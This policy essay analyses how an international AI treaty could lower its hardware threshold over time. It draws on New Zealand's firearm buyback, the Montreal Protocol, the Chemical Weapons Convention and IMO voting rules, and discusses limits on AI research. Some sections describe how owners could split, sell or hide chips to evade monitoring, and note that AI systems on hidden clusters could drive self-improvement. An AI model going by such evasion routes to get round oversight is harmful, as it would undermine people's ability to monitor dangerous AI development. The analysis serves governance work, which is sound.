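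Police paid 95% of a base price for firearms in new or nearly new condition, 70% for used ones and 25% for those in poor condition. The base prices reflected the market just before March 2019, so owners didn't bear the fall in value that the ban caused. New Zealand has no constitutional right to compensation for property, but according to the Office of the Auditor-General, the police saw payment as a way to encourage compliance and to recognize that people had bought the weapons legally. In a survey at collection events, 78% of participants thought the payment was fair. On the same scale, the laboratory would receive $350,000 for its used H100s at 2025 prices.

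The scheme also gave owners alternatives to selling. By 21 December, approved gunsmiths had permanently modified 2,717 firearms to comply with the new law, with a subsidy of up to NZ$300 each. People such as professional pest controllers could apply to keep prohibited weapons. By February 2020, police had received 1,750 applications, of which they had approved 611 and refused 117, with the rest still undecided.

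By the same month, owners had handed in or modified 61,332 firearms. The police expected compensation to reach about NZ$120 million, within the NZ$150 million the government had set aside. But administration cost up to NZ$35 million, nearly twice the police's original estimate of NZ$18 million. The price list grew from 314 types of firearm to 454 during the scheme because officials had not known what people owned. A government buying AI hardware would have fewer models to price, but new ones would appear every year.

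Nobody knows what share of the prohibited firearms the scheme collected. Police estimates of the original number ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000, so the firearms collected could be nearly all of them or only a quarter. Two years later, the police reported in the Office of the Auditor-General's *Progress in addressing audit findings from the 2020 firearms buy-back and amnesty* that they still had no baseline for measuring compliance. They had stopped trying to improve the estimate after economists advised that even a large investment would leave it unreliable. Owners could turn a legal firearm into a prohibited one by changing its parts, and import records didn't match the new legal categories.

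Some prohibited weapons remain in circulation. RNZ (2026) reports that police seized 57 in 2024 and 120 in 2025. The increase might mean that more of these weapons are reaching criminals or that police are finding more of them, so it is weak evidence of how many owners ignored the ban.

An AI treaty would start with better information than firearms regulation did in one respect, because a few companies make most AI chips and many sales leave records. But owners could cross the legal line just as easily as they could with firearms. A server with eight H100s is legal under the lower threshold, and adding a ninth chip beside it creates a covered cluster.

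### Selling, splitting and hiding before the cut

Owners who expect a cut can prepare for it. The laboratory could sell one of its servers to a company across town. After the cut, each of them would own eight H100s and neither would have to report them, though the number of unmonitored chips would be the same as before.

An honest sale still helps, since each new owner would need four years instead of two to perform 10^24 operations. But the two owners could secretly link their servers, or the sale could be fake. A rush of sales would also lower second-hand prices, and the people most eager to buy might be those who planned to hide what they bought.

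The draft forbids governments to split up or conceal chips to avoid consolidating covered clusters in the treaty's first 120 days, but its wording doesn't clearly apply to a later cut to the threshold. Before that cut, the laboratory's sixteen H100s aren't a covered cluster, so dividing them looks like an ordinary sale. Members could close this gap by basing the new duties on what each owner had on an earlier date, such as the day the Technical Body first proposed the change. An owner who sold a server after that date would have to say who bought it.

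Surprise would also help sometimes. Six days after the Christchurch attack, New Zealand's government reclassified many semi-automatic firearms by emergency order, so that most people could no longer buy them while Parliament prepared the ban. A treaty body could freeze sales of hardware in the affected range before it announced a lower threshold. But it couldn't surprise owners if the cut followed a schedule or an index, and if a council debated each cut for months, news of it would probably leak.

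### Registering hardware below the threshold

A treaty could separate the duty to register hardware from the duty to move it. Anyone with more than one H100-equivalent might have to report the hardware's location and serial numbers, while only clusters above sixteen H100-equivalents would have to move to monitored sites. When the threshold fell to eight, inspectors would already know which laboratories were newly covered and could tell them where to send their servers. The inspectors would also know how much space and money they needed for the moves.

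Scher and colleagues considered registering all chips and sales above one H100-equivalent but left this out of their draft, which includes only "reasonable efforts" to monitor such sales. They expected few chips to remain unaccounted for once governments had catalogued the covered clusters, and thought informants would help reveal new ones. That makes sense if the threshold stays at sixteen H100-equivalents. Once members plan to lower it, they most need to know about the hardware just below it, which at that size is already hard to find by other means.

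New Zealand's experience supports registering first. Before the ban, owners of military-style semi-automatics needed a special endorsement, and police kept records of those weapons but not of most others. The records were imperfect, with totals ranging from 13,175 to 15,037. By 20 February 2020, according to the Office of the Auditor-General, owners had handed in 10,009 of these firearms and police were processing another 4,211. That left about 817 to trace, or 5% of the higher total. The owners themselves may explain part of this result, since people who had accepted extra checks were probably more likely to obey the new law. But police also had a list of specific weapons to follow up, which they lacked for most other firearms.

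Registering items that people already own is slow. New Zealand opened a register for all lawfully held firearms in June 2023. New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026) reports that three years later it included 63% of licence holders and 683,435 firearms, and projects 1.1 million firearms by mid-2028. If an AI treaty's threshold fell threefold a year, it would reach a single H100-equivalent long before a hardware register built at that pace was complete. The register would therefore have to be nearly complete when the cuts began, and members would have to add smaller hardware to it before the threshold fell to the smallest size it already covered.

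Owners may suspect that registering their chips is the first step towards losing them, and under a falling threshold they would be right. Governments could make registration worthwhile by paying full compensation only for registered hardware and guaranteeing its owners remote use of it. They would also have to keep the register secure, because thieves and evaders could use it to find chips. In December 2019 an unauthorised change to New Zealand's firearm buyback system potentially exposed owners' details to dealers, and police said one dealer had looked at them.

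Registration could eventually allow more owners to keep their chips on site. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring devices built into chips would take two to five years to develop. They think technicians could then fit the technology to existing chips within another one to two years, provided governments were already tracking those chips. The laboratory could then move its servers back on site and let inspectors check them remotely.

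## Which decision rules could carry a tightening past objections?

Paying owners fairly and registering their chips early would make a lower threshold easier to bear, but governments would still have to let it take effect. They may refuse even if they all accept that algorithms have improved.

### Why lowering the threshold is harder than raising it

A threshold is easy to change before the treaty is adopted. In August 2025 Aaron Scher of MIRI presented an early version of the draft in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), with a threshold of eight H100-equivalents. The version published three months later raised it to sixteen. If governments adopted sixteen and later wanted to return to eight, they would have to impose new duties on people who had bought hardware on the understanding that it was exempt.

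Those owners can complain to their governments. The cut benefits everyone by slightly reducing the chance that somebody trains a dangerous model in secret, but few people would campaign for it.

Opposition would probably grow with each cut in the threshold, because small clusters are more common than large ones. Suppose 1,000 owners have clusters above the first threshold, and the number of covered owners triples each time the threshold falls by two-thirds. The first cut adds 2,000 owners, the second 6,000 and the third 18,000. Each owner added by the third cut has about a ninth as much hardware as one added by the first. Better algorithms may have made that hardware just as dangerous, but a government would find this hard to explain to someone with a single chip.

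The burden also differs between countries. Large American and Chinese data centres are monitored at any of these thresholds, so a cut from sixteen to eight changes nothing for them. It affects those countries' universities and small firms, which hold little of their computing power. In a country whose only AI hardware belongs to a few universities, the same cut could bring nearly all of it under the treaty at once. The country would then need a declared facility that foreign inspectors could reach, and Scher and colleagues suggest that the journey take at most 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If the country had no suitable building, it would have to pay for one or send its chips abroad.

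Rivals may also suspect each other's motives. Suppose China proposed measuring chip speed at 8 bits instead of 16. That would better indicate what an evader could do, but it would raise the score of NVIDIA's Rubin chips more than most, and American officials might see it as an attack on a US company. Chinese officials could be equally wary of an American proposal that relied on test results from American models. In both cases, the proposal could be correct and still help the country that made it.

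### What the veto protects

Scher and colleagues describe their MIRI draft agreement as resilient to short-term pressure to relax its limits, because every member of the Executive Council has to consent. That is a real advantage, since American computer makers got a higher export limit in only about five months in 2001, and under the draft they would also have had to persuade the Chinese government.

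But the veto keeps the number fixed even as the level of safety it provides falls. One government would probably never get the other to agree to raise the threshold from 16 to 48 H100-equivalents. If algorithms improve threefold a year, though, it can get the same effect by blocking every reduction for a year, which it can do by continuing to ask for more evidence.

The draft is also inconsistent about what happens when members do nothing. An ordinary technical change seems to pass unless it is vetoed, whereas an emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Because the draft sets no deadline for vetoes, a government could leave owners unsure for months whether a proposed cut would take effect.

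The number of vetoes may grow, since the draft allows other countries to join the Council. If each of n members has a chance v of vetoing any one cut, and their decisions are independent, the chance that c cuts in a row all pass is:

**(1 − v)^(n × c)**

If each of two members has a 20% chance of vetoing a cut to the threshold, a single cut passes 64% of the time, and three yearly cuts all pass 26% of the time. With five members, the figures are 33% and 4%. Real governments don't decide independently, and one that objected to the first cut would probably object to the next. Still, a veto is a much bigger problem for a threshold that needs frequent revision than for one that members expect to change once in a generation.

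### Changing what happens when members disagree

Negotiators could keep the same members and expert advice but choose a different default, which is what happens if the members don't agree. The table is based on threefold yearly progress and three years of deadlock, starting from 16 H100-equivalents.

| Default | Threshold after three years | What one objecting government can do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
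| A change needs unanimity | 16 | Stop every cut | The threshold becomes 27 times too loose |
| A proposed change stands unless all members object | 0.6, if the experts propose keeping pace | Nothing, unless the others join it | Overcautious experts are hard to stop |
| The number tightens automatically unless members renew it | 0.6, if the preset rate is threefold | Force a cut by refusing to renew | Cuts continue after progress has stopped |

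The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses the second default for rulings in trade disputes. A ruling takes effect unless every member present agrees to reject it, and the winning country has no reason to agree. The United States could not veto rulings it disliked, but appointing judges to the WTO's appeals body still required consensus. The United States repeatedly blocked appointments, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear new appeals.

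A government could do much the same under the MIRI draft even if it lost its veto over the threshold. It could leave the Technical Body without a head or money by refusing to agree to a new Director-General or a budget. To prevent this, the treaty could keep the current Director-General in office and repeat the last budget until the Council agreed on new ones.

Automatic tightening moves the power to obstruct from the government that wants a looser limit to the one that wants a stricter one. That seems safer while algorithms are improving quickly. But if progress stopped, a government could refuse to keep the current limit simply because the next cut would hurt its rival's universities more than its own. If evidence, rather than a vote, could halt a scheduled cut, this risk would be smaller, provided the members trusted whoever judged the evidence.

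A treaty could also use different rules for lowering and raising thresholds. A lower threshold would stand unless all Council members objected, while a higher one would need their unanimous consent. This would preserve the protection against relaxation that Scher and colleagues want, but no single member could veto a tightening. It would also make mistakes hard to correct, because any one government could keep a threshold that was too low. Each cut could therefore expire after, say, two years unless the Technical Body confirmed it with new evidence.

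### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

Countries have already accepted treaties in which a technical limit can change without every parliament ratifying the change. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members can use a procedure called adjustment to tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already lists.

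The *Montreal Protocol* requires members to base an adjustment on scientific and technical assessments. The secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. Members must try for consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. A note in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the rule that the decision binds all parties, normally six months after the depositary (the UN official who keeps the treaty's records) notifies them. A country that voted against an adjustment must obey it or leave the treaty.

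The two-thirds originally had to include countries responsible for at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals. This protected the big consumers, whose cooperation mattered most. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 and published by UNEP (the UN's environment agency) replaced that condition. The two-thirds must now include a majority of the developing countries that get special treatment under the protocol and a majority of the other members.

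In December 1995 the members used an adjustment to lower the cap on HCFCs, chemicals that industry had adopted as a less harmful substitute for CFCs. Each developed country's cap had been its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 3.1% of its 1989 CFC consumption. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered the 3.1% to 2.8%. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments*, the new figure would bind every member from 5 August 1996, eight months after the meeting.

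Adding a chemical to the treaty requires an amendment rather than an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. The members used both procedures at a meeting in September 1997, and the United Nations announced the adjustments separately from the other changes because different rules applied to them. An AI treaty could make the same distinction, so that a vote could lower the number of H100-equivalents but not, for example, extend the treaty to a kind of hardware it had never covered.

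The voting conditions would be harder to copy. If a cut needed the support of countries with at least half of the world's AI chips, the United States would probably have a veto on its own. A two-thirds vote of all members would remove that veto, but most countries have no large data centres and might vote against the next cut because it would fall mainly on their universities. Requiring separate majorities among countries with large data centres and among the rest would at least prevent either group from imposing a cut on the other.

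In practice, the Montreal Protocol's members have adopted adjustments by consensus, so the treaty offers little evidence of what a major power would do after losing a vote. The possibility of a vote probably still gives governments a reason to negotiate, because one that refuses every compromise may have to obey a text it had no part in writing.

### Nerve agents and the Chemical Weapons Convention

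Scher and colleagues cite a different treaty as a model for technical changes, the Chemical Weapons Convention. It bans all chemical weapons, but its inspection system relies on lists of particular chemicals, called schedules. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, a single negative vote defeats an ordinary amendment, while a change to the schedules has an easier route:

1. The Director-General of the treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), evaluates the proposal within 60 days.
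2. The agency's Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the Council supports the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change passes.
4. If any member objects, the decision goes to the next conference of all members, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus.
5. The change normally binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces its approval.

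An objection delays a change and forces a debate, but it doesn't block the proposal. If nobody objects, the process takes about a year.

The first test of this procedure for Schedule 1, which lists the most dangerous chemicals, came after somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed, and it was on none of the schedules. A second exposure in June killed a woman. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes how published reports had mentioned such agents for years without leading to a change in the schedules.

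The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals in October 2018. Russia, which denied Britain's accusation that it was responsible for the attack, proposed a rival package of five additions in November. In January 2019 the Council approved the Western proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. This was the first change to Schedule 1 that the Council had approved since the treaty took effect in 1997 (Sanders-Zakre, 2019). In February the Council voted down the Russian package, largely because the agency's staff had found that one of the additions did not meet the criteria for the list.

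Russia then used its right to object to the Western proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian one, so both proposals went to the full conference. By then Russia had modified its proposal, and on 27 November 2019 the members adopted the two together by consensus. According to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), they took effect for all members on 7 June 2020. Russia's objection delayed the Western proposal by roughly eight months, since it could otherwise have taken effect in about October 2019.

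This is encouraging evidence that a technical change can pass despite an objection from a major power that suspects its rivals' motives. It helped that Russia could register its disagreement without vetoing the change and that the final deal included chemicals it had proposed. An American proposal to lower the hardware threshold might likewise pass more easily alongside a measure China wanted, such as a stricter limit on memory.

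But adding the nerve agents was much easier than lowering a hardware threshold would be. No industry depended on selling Novichoks, and Kelle could not tell how many countries the new rules affected. Even so, the Western proposal took almost twenty months to come into effect. In that time a hardware threshold would become 6 times too loose at threefold yearly progress and 19 times too loose at sixfold. The new list also had gaps. In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not itself listed.

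Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing language for their MIRI draft from the Chemical Weapons Convention's article on amendments and technical changes. That distinction alone would not be enough to carry a tightening past an objection. The Convention lets a conference overrule a member that objects, but under the MIRI draft nobody can overrule a member of the Executive Council.

### Silence as consent at the International Maritime Organization

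Shipping treaties originally required a large share of their members, such as two-thirds, to formally accept each amendment. Many governments were slow to do the paperwork even when they had no objection, so amendments took years to come into force. Under tacit acceptance, the solution the IMO describes, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough members object before then.

An amendment to the main treaty on ship safety first needs a two-thirds majority in committee. Under the text in *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, it then fails only if more than a third of the members object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the members' total tonnage. A similar rule applies to the treaty on pollution from ships. In August 1999 the deadline for objecting to an amendment to that treaty passed with one objection on record, far too few to stop it. Governments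 later used this procedure, known as tacit acceptance, to bring forward the phase-out of single-hull oil tankers.

Unlike the other two procedures, tacit acceptance generally leaves an objecting government free of the new rule. This is tolerable in shipping because other countries can enforce the rule when the objector's ships enter their ports. AI chips can stay in the objector's territory, beyond this kind of enforcement. If China could exempt itself from a cut in the threshold to eight H100-equivalents, American laboratories would have to send servers to monitored sites while Chinese laboratories kept theirs. The United States would be unlikely to accept that for long, so a right to opt out could work much like a veto.

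Tacit acceptance also cannot help an amendment that is never adopted. In 2025 IMO members agreed on a net-zero framework for shipping, which would set a fuel standard and charge ships for some of their greenhouse gas emissions. A group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked its formal adoption later that year, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The framework was largely unchanged after talks in September 2026 (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, 2026). But this week's meeting approved a weaker text and postponed adoption again, with talks to continue in 2027. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) attributes the delay to a handful of countries, although most supported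 the core design.

A rule that counts silence as consent can overcome indifference, but a determined major power can still win by persuading others to delay. *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026) describes the American campaign as a test of whether international bodies can defy the United States. The result so far is discouraging for anyone hoping to outvote Washington on AI chips.

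All three treaties also leave time between a decision and its effect so that governments can prepare. The table shows how the same delay would affect a hardware threshold.

| Change | Wait after adoption | Error at threefold progress | Error at sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCFC cap, 1995 | 8 months | 2.1 times too loose | 3.3 times too loose |
| Nerve agents, 2019 | 6 months | 1.8 times too loose | 2.6 times too loose |
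| Single-hull tankers, 2003 | 16 months | 4.3 times too loose | 11 times too loose |

An AI treaty could shorten the wait for owners who had already registered their chips. Members could also base the new threshold on a forecast for the date it takes effect, rather than on conditions at the time of the vote.

### Would major powers accept such rules for AI chips?

The main argument for binding a government that objected is that one large exception could undo the cut, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous if it comes from the country that voted no. Each power would also gain something by giving up its veto, because its rival would lose its veto too. The United States, China and Russia have all joined the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, so they have accepted in principle that a majority can change a technical limit against their wishes.

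They had much less at stake in those treaties. Scher contrasts CFC sales of around $10 billion with NVIDIA's stock-market value of $4 trillion. Sales and stock-market value aren't directly comparable, but Scher's rough guess is that the AI industry is about thirty times larger than the CFC industry was. AI is also useful for the same reason that it is dangerous, and many people don't yet see it as a threat, whereas few governments needed convincing that nerve agents were harmful.

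American law could be another obstacle. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court refused to treat a later decision by the Montreal Protocol's members as binding law in American courts. The judges thought doing so would raise constitutional doubts about handing lawmaking to an international body. The case concerned exemptions for a pesticide, so it doesn't settle whether a formal adjustment would be binding in American courts. But American officials would probably want Congress to approve the revision procedure explicitly, and perhaps to limit the changes it could make.

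Enforcement seems to me the most serious objection. Foreign inspectors can do little to find clusters of eight or sixteen chips without the host government's help. A government that had lost a vote could formally accept the new threshold but search half-heartedly, and the other members might never be able to prove it. Binding rules are easier to enforce on large data centres, but lowering the threshold to this level doesn't affect those.

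A government that loses a vote could also leave the treaty. To deter this, the MIRI draft requires a departing country to surrender or disable its covered clusters. The United States and China might together enforce that against a small country, but they could hardly enforce it against each other. If either expected to lose a vote, it might threaten beforehand to leave, and the others would probably back down, so a formal power to overrule it would be of little use.

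Support for a tightening depends largely on what governments believe about the danger. Scher points out that a superintelligence beyond anyone's control would also destroy the country that built it, which isn't true of a nuclear arsenal. A government convinced of this would want the threshold lowered as algorithms improve, even if the cuts hurt its own laboratories. A government that thought it could control such a system would see each cut as the loss of a possible advantage, whatever the voting rule.

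The powers might still accept a limited version. They could agree in advance to let the Technical Body lower the threshold to as few as four H100-equivalents, by no more than a factor of three in any year, unless both powers object. If only one objected, the cut would go ahead after a public review of perhaps 60 days. Any cut below four would need both powers' consent. This resembles the Montreal Protocol, whose members gave up their veto over the numbers but kept control over what the treaty covers.

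If algorithms improved threefold a year, the threshold would fall to four in about 15 months. If they improved sixfold, the yearly limit on cuts would keep the threshold from falling any faster, so it would reach four on the same date but would already be 2.4 times too high. After that, either government could again block further cuts, which would affect people who own only a few chips.

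## How low can the threshold go, and could limits on research spare it?

Even with good rules for lowering the threshold, members couldn't usefully keep lowering it forever. Eventually it would cover clusters too small for inspectors to find and, lower still, home computers.

### Where enforcement runs out

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters become hard to find below about 100 chips. Their tables of search methods show that satellites and power monitoring work well only for sites of about 10,000 chips or more, which need their own substations and give off a lot of heat. Sixteen H100s, by contrast, draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car.

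At a threshold of sixteen chips, they rate four methods as very useful to a government searching its own territory: mandatory reporting, payments to owners, sting operations and monitoring of the black market. Reporting and payments depend on owners coming forward, while stings and market monitoring catch people only when they buy or sell chips. For a single H100, they list no methods and give "Never" as the date by which inspectors would have registered it. They think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for 6,000 to 62,000 clusters of sixteen.

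Whatever the legal threshold is, the hardware an evader can use depends on what inspectors can find. Suppose they reliably find clusters of more than 100 H100s but miss most smaller ones. An evader can then run 100 H100s, which reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in 117 days, whether the threshold is sixteen or five. The lower threshold would still help somewhat, because inspectors who came across a cluster of ten could act on it and there would be fewer unmonitored chips to buy or steal. But better searching would help more, since finding clusters down to sixteen instead of 100 would offset about 20 months of algorithmic progress at threefold a year.

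Searching might get easier with time. Article VI of the MIRI draft has inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory until someone installs it in a declared facility, so the stock of untracked chips could only shrink. If chips last about five years, most of that stock would be gone by the end of that period, and a threshold of a few chips might become enforceable. The draft isn't quite consistent here, because Article V lets small clusters stay outside declared facilities. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett suggests that governments start before any treaty exists by limiting direct sales to small buyers and steering them towards rented computing.

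Tracking AI chips does little to monitor home computers. The most powerful have about a third of an H100's capacity, while many laptops have perhaps only a few thousandths. A threshold below about 0.3 H100-equivalents would therefore start to cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say that trying would be morally undesirable anyway. Barnett thinks limits on computing would probably become unworkable altogether if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

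At threefold yearly progress, the safe level falls from sixteen to 0.3 in about three and a half years, and at sixfold in a little over two. Once it is below what inspectors can enforce, members face the same problem as the export officials, who had no sensible limit left to choose. The officials could raise their limit and accept a weaker control, but if treaty members did so, somebody could train a dangerous model in secret. Cutting the limit on training runs wouldn't help either, because nobody would be monitoring the clusters below the threshold. The members' remaining option is to stop the safe level from falling by slowing algorithmic progress.

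### What the draft would restrict

Article VIII covers four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training over many sites, or to get around the training limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would decide which of this research may continue under monitoring and which is banned. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay unrestricted unless it advanced general AI abilities.

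The restrictions on chips also help, because the threshold takes longer to reach household machines that improve more slowly. If PCs stopped improving, a threshold falling threefold a year would take about four years to reach them instead of three. The drafters' second reason for including chip design is that more efficient chips use less electricity and are easier to hide. They add that the list might later have to include research on consumer hardware suited to training.

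The whitelist of approved techniques for monitored training runs supports the research ban, because someone who discovered a better method on hidden chips could not openly try it on a large cluster. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers this check especially valuable, because covert projects would want to use the large monitored clusters for their final training. The check matters most for methods whose benefits appear only at scale, and it would not catch a method that already works on sixteen chips.

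### How much hardware does a new idea need?

If new training methods came only from large clusters, the chip limits would slow research by themselves and a ban would be unnecessary. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined where past methods came from. The study lists 36 pretraining techniques used in two strong open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including techniques inherited from earlier versions. For the paper that introduced each technique, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the experiments and worked out the speed of the hardware.

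The transformer is the most striking case. Its inventors used one machine with eight NVIDIA P100s, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. Their experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations in total. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, sixteen H100s could repeat them all in 42 minutes.

Nine of the 36 techniques took almost no operations to develop, because they are faster ways to do the same mathematics and can be checked without training a model. Some still needed many chips at once. Developing ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory needs among many processors, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

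Barnett then estimated that researchers limited to eight H100s could still have developed about half of the techniques. A cap on total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would also have left about half possible. A treaty that lowered its threshold to eight H100s would therefore still leave enough unmonitored hardware to develop about half of the advances behind two leading models of 2024.

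The count may even overstate the cap's effect, since it gives the transformer the same weight as a minor adjustment. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer accounted for most of the efficiency gained up to 2023, and it would have fallen well below the cap.

Other features of the study suggest the opposite. It leaves out failed experiments, and often the later, larger tests that showed a technique was worth using. According to Scher, engineers at the big companies say that many ideas do well in small trials and then disappoint. Gundlach and colleagues also expect limits on computing to obstruct both the discovery and the use of new methods. Recent ideas have also needed more hardware than old ones. The speed of the hardware used to develop each technique grew 2.1-fold a year. If that continues, the typical new idea in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, enough that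 inspectors have some chance of finding them.

That trend is only slightly reassuring, though. Researchers with more chips ran bigger experiments, so part of the growth probably reflects how many chips they had rather than how many their ideas required. Barnett acknowledges that researchers with less computing power would stop bad experiments sooner and look for methods that suit small machines. The study concludes that caps on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

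### A model in which computing drives progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give more reason for hope. They measure ability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time. In their model it depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A, which improves like this:

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

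E is the computing spent on experiments, λ is how strongly progress responds to it, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, efficiency can grow at a steady percentage rate only if E grows too. In the long run, halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and the time horizon. OpenAI's own spending plans slow down near the end of the decade, and under the model this slowdown delays AI that can do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033.

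The result assumes that only experiments drive research, so the number of researchers doesn't matter. It also assumes that computing for experiments and for final training runs grows at the same rate, and that AI systems cannot speed up research without more computing, which rules out a "software-only singularity". Including human researchers changes the result little. Halving the growth of computing then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

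The evidence is thinner for the equation for A, which is the part that matters to a treaty. Whitfill and colleagues checked that the time horizon rises predictably with training compute within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and the fit was good. That supports the link between training compute and ability, but it doesn't test the equation for A, which they took from the economics of innovation. Computing and algorithms both improved steadily from 2019 to 2025, so we can't tell from the record whether slower growth in one would have slowed the other. They estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, with a range from 2 to 37.

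If the equation is roughly right, it gives an idea of what a treaty could gain. An estimate for OpenAI that they cite puts λ/β at 0.95, so set both λ and β to 1 for simplicity and start from threefold progress. If the treaty then holds research computing at a constant fraction f of its opening level, efficiency after t years has grown by a factor of:

**1 + 1.1 × f × t**

(The 1.1 is the natural logarithm of 3.) Progress continues, but it adds a similar amount each year instead of multiplying.

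| Research computing under the treaty | Efficiency gain after 3 years | Safe threshold after 3 years | Safe threshold after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 27-fold | 0.6 | 0.0003 |
| Frozen at its opening level | 4.3-fold | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Cut to 10% | 1.3-fold | 12 | 7.6 |
| Cut to 1% | 1.03-fold | 15.5 | 14.4 |

Freezing research computing helps a lot, keeping the safe threshold above one H100 for ten years, but by the end inspectors would still have to find clusters of one or two chips. In the last two rows, the treaty could leave its threshold near where it began, or cut it once to eight chips.

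To get there, the treaty has to shrink research well below its present level, and chip limits alone may not be enough, because half the past ideas needed no more than eight H100s. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the effort behind it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, mostly because companies would stop paying for it and few people would risk prison. Scher calls this figure speculative, and it measures effort rather than computing. The equation also describes smooth averages, so even a 99% cut leaves some chance of another breakthrough like the transformer.

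### When AI systems do the research

The assumption that research can't speed up without more computing looks weaker than it did in 2025. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports the company's estimate that Claude led 26% of this work in August. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how much of it was automated. The share Claude led was under 1% in February. In August, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none entirely on its own.

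Claude did the grading, and a share of tasks doesn't directly measure speed. A company whose model leads a quarter of the work may still wait just as long for its experiments to finish. Even so, this makes a premise of the MIRI draft out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence substantially just by running, which is partly why the draft lets people keep using them.

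An evader with a good enough model needs fewer experts. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 at reproducing published research from its code and data, and fifteen months later they had nearly saturated the benchmark. A hidden cluster could both run an AI researcher and test its ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that an AI told to improve itself on fixed hardware might find methods that make better and better use of small training runs. Such methods would weaken a hardware threshold the most.

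In the version of the equation that includes staff, labour accounts for about two-thirds of research input. By this equation, if computing for experiments stayed frozen while AI labour doubled every year, efficiency would still improve about 1.6-fold annually in the long run, and a safe threshold of sixteen would fall to one in just over six years. On frozen hardware, AI labour can double only if each model needs half as much computing to run, or does twice as much work with the same amount. It is unclear whether this could continue for long, because the gains would have to keep coming from the research itself.

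Scher thinks AI-led research would be easier for inspectors to monitor in one respect. Reading everything a human scientist writes is a serious intrusion, but few people would object to inspectors reading everything an AI writes. Data centres could scan what their models are working on and block forbidden research, much as AI companies already look for users who want help with weapons. This covers only monitored chips, so Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, and one that gets worse as models improve. While research still needs human experts, an evader has to assemble both people and chips, and inspectors can look for either, but once AI can replace the experts, inspectors can look only for chips.

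### Objections to limiting research

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They defend it for AI because AI improves through both computing and algorithms, so blocking only one would let progress continue through the other. They also argue that algorithms can probably still improve a great deal, since people learn from far less data than current AI does.

The most obvious harm is to science. The exemption for particular applications helps, but the boundary is hard to draw. A better way to train a model that reads X-rays may also improve the training of chatbots, and its inventor might not know. Scher proposes that researchers in sensitive areas register their plans in advance, but admits that it is hard to predict where research will lead. Automated review could make this quick for most projects, but it would be slowest for the unusual ideas that matter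 most to science, because those are the hardest to classify.

Censorship is a related worry. The drafters point to American law, which since 1946 has treated information on nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone creates it. Courts have not settled whether that rule is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. The drafters also cite the export rules that held back civilian cryptography until 1996. That precedent is awkward for them because strong encryption had spread around the world well before then.

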